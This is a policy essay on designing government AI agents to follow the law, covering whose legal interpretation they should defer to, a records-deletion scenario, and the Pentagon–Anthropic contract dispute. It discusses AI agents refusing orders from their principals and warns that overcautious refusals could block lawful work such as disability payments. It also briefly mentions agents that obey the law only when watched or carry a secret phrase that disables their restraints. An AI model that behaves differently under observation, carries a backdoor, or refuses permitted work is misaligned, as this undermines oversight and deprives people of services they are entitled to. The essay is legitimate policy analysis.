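*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts this design with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that helps its boss. A henchman could look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop might expose the drugs.

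AI agents that obey illegal orders would be especially dangerous in government, where fear of punishment restrains many human officials. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) borrows an example from Justice Sotomayor, who imagined a president ordering Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and prosecutors could charge them if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. In a less dramatic example, a tax agency's AI agents single out political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

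Lawsuits and fines work badly against the government because legal immunities protect officials and the state. The proposal would therefore have Congress fund government AI agents only if the agency first showed, by a specified test, that they followed the law. The law currently places duties only on persons, which excludes software, so it would also have to give AI agents duties of their own, though no rights.

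*Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents obey some laws but not all, especially central parts of constitutional and criminal law. It would let agents take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. The proposal also depends on solving open engineering problems, since an agent might follow the law only while someone is watching, or a secret phrase might switch off its restraints.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer law to ethics as the main constraint on these agents. People disagree about which values a company should build into its models, whereas elected legislatures make the law and courts interpret it. This is a good reason for an agent to follow a statute, but a weaker one to follow the reading of it by the president's own lawyers.

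### How an agent would work out the law

One of the two methods in the article's research agenda is for the agent to rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases. But the agent might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and acting on them could disrupt the legal system. It might also find no definite answer in the law.

Alternatively, the agent could predict how a court would rule. This ties its decisions to an authority that most people accept, but courts never get to interpret many of the rules that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Morrison's study of OLC on this point.

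Predictions should also be limited in what they take into account. An agent should not conclude that an action is lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe a judge or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Federal judges face a mild version of this problem when they apply state law and must predict how the state's highest court would rule. They may base the prediction on that court's past decisions, but not on the belief that its swing justice takes bribes.

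The agenda does not settle whose interpretation of the law counts when the executive branch already has one. It asks whether a law requiring such agents would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but they want an "airtight" one because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power.

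Whether "law-following" means anything can depend on whose interpretation of the law an AI uses. An agent that treated OLC's opinions as the law would have accepted the August 2002 torture memo, and testers who used those opinions as their answer key would have given it a perfect score.

### Does Executive Order 14215 reach software?

*Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), a presidential order printed in the Federal Register, makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling on "all employees". That may seem to answer the question, but the order takes its definition of "employee" from a federal personnel statute, section 2105 of Title 5. As reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 USC 2105*, that section covers officers and individuals who were appointed to the civil service by a listed official, are performing a federal function, and work under such an official's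 supervision.

An AI agent may perform a federal function under supervision, but nobody appoints it to the civil service, and it is hard to call it an "individual", so the order does not apply directly to software.

The order does apply to the employee who runs the software. Suppose she sets up an agent to treat the Presidential Records Act as valid after OLC has said it is not. Setting up the agent is part of her official duties, and OLC's opinion controls her in those duties, so she should probably configure it to follow OLC. The exception is where a statute requires something else, because the order applies only so far as existing law allows. The order also bars her from advancing a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States", but an agent that declines to delete a file does not obviously announce anyone's position.

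A president could close this gap by adding "and automated systems" to the order, so the current wording does not show what the rule should be.

### Four rules and one request

Suppose the White House uses an AI agent to manage its records. On April 2, 2026, an aide tells it to delete several thousand text messages that staff exchanged about tariffs, and points out that a two-page email summarizes them.

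Under the Presidential Records Act, the president must get the Archivist's written views before destroying such messages. If the Archivist thinks Congress may have a special interest in them, Congress receives notice and the president must wait at least 60 days. But OLC declared the act unconstitutional on April 1, and the White House Counsel's new rules of April 2 did not require staff to keep texts that another record covered. *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), by CREW, one of the groups that sued, adds that the rules let staff discard even unique messages if they considered them "ministerial".

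The aide repeats the request after the court's injunction takes effect at 9 a.m. on May 26. Under the order, in *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026), the White House Office may not "destroy or delete" presidential records except through the act's disposal procedure, which nobody has started.

| Rule for the agent | April 2 | After May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference: follow OLC and the attorney general until they or the president change the answer | Deletes | Deletes, unless one of them says to obey the injunction |
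| Deference until a court rules: follow them unless a court has decided otherwise | Deletes | Keeps |
| Conditional deference: presume an opinion right if it is published, reasoned and not contrary to controlling precedent | Depends on how closely it checks the reasoning | Keeps |
| Own judgment: use its own best view of the law, with power only to decline and report | Probably keeps, and reports the request | Keeps, and reports the request |

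#### Full deference

The case for full deference rests on the democratic argument behind Executive Order 14215. Voters can hold a president accountable, but nobody elects an AI model or the company that trained it. Goldsmith made a similar point in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein described an AI "oracle", trained on the president's preferences, that officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. Goldsmith asked why this would be dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI is "constrained by law".

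Rozenshtein replied that the words "constrained by law" were "doing a lot of work". Even more depends on those words under full deference, because the constraint is then whatever the president's lawyers have concluded. A single biased opinion would also change every agent's behavior at once.

Human officials are supposed to follow OLC too, but some of them object. If fifty records officers received the same unlawful instruction, which OLC had approved, and each independently had only a 5 percent chance of objecting, there would be about a 92 percent chance that at least one of them would object. Fifty copies of an AI agent that always follows OLC would all comply.

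The rule becomes hard to defend after May 26. Because OLC has not withdrawn its opinion, the agent keeps deleting and exposes the White House Office to punishment for contempt of court. Even under the convention that binds human officials, a court can override OLC's answer.

#### Deference until a court rules

Adding an exception for courts fixes this problem and requires relatively little legal judgment from the agent. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. Software might handle parts of compliance better than people. For example, the May injunction lets staff send official messages on Signal if they forward a complete copy to an official account within 20 days. An agent could track that deadline for every message.

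The agent still needs to know when a court's decision displaces an OLC opinion. Judge Bates issued his opinion on May 20, six days before the injunction took effect, and the injunction did not cover the National Archives. If any court's reasoning displaces OLC, the White House agent should have stopped deleting on May 20, and an agent at the Archives should have followed Bates too. If only a binding order counts, the White House agent could have kept deleting for those six days. A sensible compromise would be to follow a trial judge's order only where it applies, but an appeals court's reasoning wherever that court's precedents bind. An agent doing this would have to change course again if the appeals court reversed Bates, though Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* that the court sharply questioned the administration's argument in October.

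Even the injunction needs some interpretation, because it does not bind President Trump, and he might give the instruction himself. According to The Daily Record (2026), Bates wrote that records the president creates and sends to staff still trigger the staff's duties. The agent works for the White House Office, which the injunction does bind, so it should keep the messages no matter who gives the instruction.

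Speed is a more serious problem. The injunction took effect 54 days after the first request, which is quick for a constitutional case, but the agent could have deleted the messages in minutes. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that government AI will act too fast for courts to intervene, leaving injured people to seek remedies afterward. This rule also has the same result as full deference on the many questions that no court will hear.

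A delay would help in cases like this one. The agent could move the messages to locked storage until a court had time to act, which would do the White House almost no harm if OLC turned out to be right. But a delay is much less useful for an urgent military order.

#### Conditional deference

Under this rule, the agent would give no special weight to an OLC opinion that was secret or that gave only a conclusion. If OLC wanted the agent to follow its advice, it would have to publish its reasoning, which its 2010 memo already favors for significant opinions.

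The April opinion shows that an agent's decision can depend on how it interprets the word "reasoned". OLC published all 52 pages within a day, and even Bates agreed that the 1977 *Nixon* decision did not control the case. An agent that checked only these features would delete the messages. An agent that also asked whether OLC had answered the main arguments against its conclusion might notice that the opinion omitted the Property Clause, and keep the messages. But it would need a good understanding of constitutional law to notice the omission, and it would then be using much of its own judgment.

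So the rule is either easy to satisfy with a long document or not very different from letting the agent use its own judgment. A person outside OLC could reduce the problem by reviewing each opinion before any agent relied on it. The government would then defend one careful review of each opinion instead of thousands of quick ones by software.

Classified opinions are also a problem for this rule. OLC's opinion on the boat strikes was still secret in late October 2026, so a military agent using the rule could not presume the opinion correct, even though the officers around the agent were expected to rely on it. Congress could perhaps count a classified opinion as published once the relevant committees had received the full text. That would let someone outside the executive branch object, but the public still could not check the reasoning.

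#### Own judgment

An agent using its own judgment would read the act, see that the messages were official records and that nobody had asked for the Archivist's views, and probably conclude that it should not delete the messages. It could offer to ask the Archivist, much as OLC suggests lawful alternatives when it rejects a plan. It would also report the deletion request, perhaps to the National Archives.

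This restores some of the friction lost when software replaces people. It also gives the agent less power than it may seem to, because the aide can still delete the messages herself. She then takes personal responsibility, and the agent's report makes her decision harder to hide. The president keeps his authority over human officials and loses only the agent's help.

The accountability problem is serious, though. Fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, just as fifty agents following OLC share OLC's. If the model misreads a statute, every copy may refuse at once and stop a lawful policy that voters chose. The error would come from a company's training, and the public can't vote the company out. An aide might also talk the agent out of a correct answer, since some models Suttle and Lillis tested gave way easily when a user objected.

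Refusing can also do harm. If an agent refuses to delete text messages, they take up some storage space, but if it refuses to send disability payments because it doubts the program's legality, it could leave people without money for rent. Limiting an agent to declining and reporting therefore protects people best when the disputed act is destructive and a human can still do the task.

The agent also needs a threshold for how likely it must be that an action is unlawful before it declines. If it declines whenever an action might be unlawful, it will be nearly useless, because clever lawyers can question the legality of almost anything. *Law-Following AI* does not set this threshold. A reasonable one might be low for killing or imprisoning someone and higher for ordinary paperwork. It is unclear whether the Presidential Records Act would be among the core laws that agents would follow most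 strictly under the article's proposal.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over a related question in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

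In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

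Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one, holding that the department had enough grounds to treat Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

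The two sides seemed to agree about much of the conduct in question. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*, Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate limits.

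The effect of a contract that permits "all lawful uses" of an AI depends on who decides what is lawful. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* cites the warrantless mass collection of Americans' phone and internet records that OLC approved under President George W. Bush. If the contract left that decision to the executive branch, it would have allowed the program for as long as OLC approved it. A contractual ban on mass surveillance could have excluded the program regardless of OLC's opinion.

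Anthropic, however, wanted to bar the two uses even if they were lawful, so it was not asking to interpret the law. This is a stronger demand than a law-following agent would make. The department had a reasonable objection that elected officials should decide how the military operates, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic could answer that a company need not sell its product for every legal purpose.

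Contractual limits need interpretation too. A writer in Lawfare supported Anthropic's lawsuit and called the government's action retaliation, but advised the company to refine its red lines. According to The Decoder, OpenAI signed a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" while announcing its own red lines against domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. If OpenAI and the department later disagree about whether a program counts as mass surveillance, the practical effect of those red lines will depend on whose reading prevails.

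The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft contract clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to provide data or analysis because of a contractor's "discretionary policies", Lawfare reported. A refusal based on a criminal statute is not obviously discretionary, so a law-following agent might comply with the clause even when it refuses on that basis. But the government could argue that the contractor made a discretionary choice when it trained the agent to trust its own reading of the statute over OLC's.

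### Should an AI follow its own past rulings?

An agent that judges its own actions will answer similar legal questions repeatedly. Suppose the records agent declines to delete the tariff messages in April, and in June another aide makes the same request in different words. The agent has to decide how much weight to give its earlier ruling.

The ruling is poor evidence of what the law is, because a model that agrees with its own earlier answer may only be repeating a mistake.

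Consistency is a better reason to follow precedent. Two people with the same case should get the same answer, and an official should not be able to reword a request until the agent agrees. But if the agent follows precedent, an official could first ask about an unusually favorable case, get permission, and then cite that permission in harder cases. A ruling should therefore become a precedent only after a person has reviewed it and recorded the facts it depended on.

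The official who wants the action should not be able to overrule the precedent. A court with authority over the agency should be able to, and so should OLC, if it does so in writing, under any rule that gives its opinions weight. The *Law-Following AI* article warns that a single trial judge could change the law for every AI agent in the country. It proposes that disputes about the law governing these agents go first to a panel of three trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already assigns certain election cases to three-judge panels. The panel would reduce the effect of one judge's unusual views, but it would not help with questions that nobody can take to court.

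Replacing the model is a harder case, because a new model may interpret a statute differently even though neither the statute nor the president has changed. Morrison did not consider the different views of a new head of OLC a good enough reason to abandon precedent, and a software update has even less democratic authority. The old model's rulings should stand until a person with authority changes them.

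The agency can still learn from the new model's disagreements. Suppose it runs the new model on 2,000 reviewed rulings and the two models differ on 60. Some of those differences will be mistakes by the old model and some by the new one, and lawyers can review them before the agency switches models. Testing all 2,000 matters because an agency that rechecked only the refusals officials complained about would make its agents more permissive with each update.

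### Reforming OLC or the effect of its opinions

In their May 2026 agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether reforms to OLC, "or the effects of its opinions", are necessary to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of government AI, and which reforms the Constitution permits. They answer neither question, but their distinction between the office and the effects of its opinions is useful.

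The obstacles to Ackerman's tribunal suggest that the office itself is difficult to change, but changing the effect of its opinions on software may be easier. Congress could leave in place the convention for human officials and fund AI agents for police work, prosecutions or surveillance only if they used conditional deference or their own judgment. This would combine the funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose with a rule about whose reading of the law the agents must accept.

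The president's lawyers would probably say that this intrudes on his power to interpret the law for his branch. Congress could answer that he may still adopt any interpretation he likes and direct his officials to act on it, and that he has no constitutional right to a machine that always obeys him. This answer is fairly strong as long as human officials can carry out his orders. If AI agents did most of the government's work, a refusal by all of them could stop him from acting at all. That dependence would strengthen his constitutional objection, but it would also increase the public's need for an agent that could refuse.
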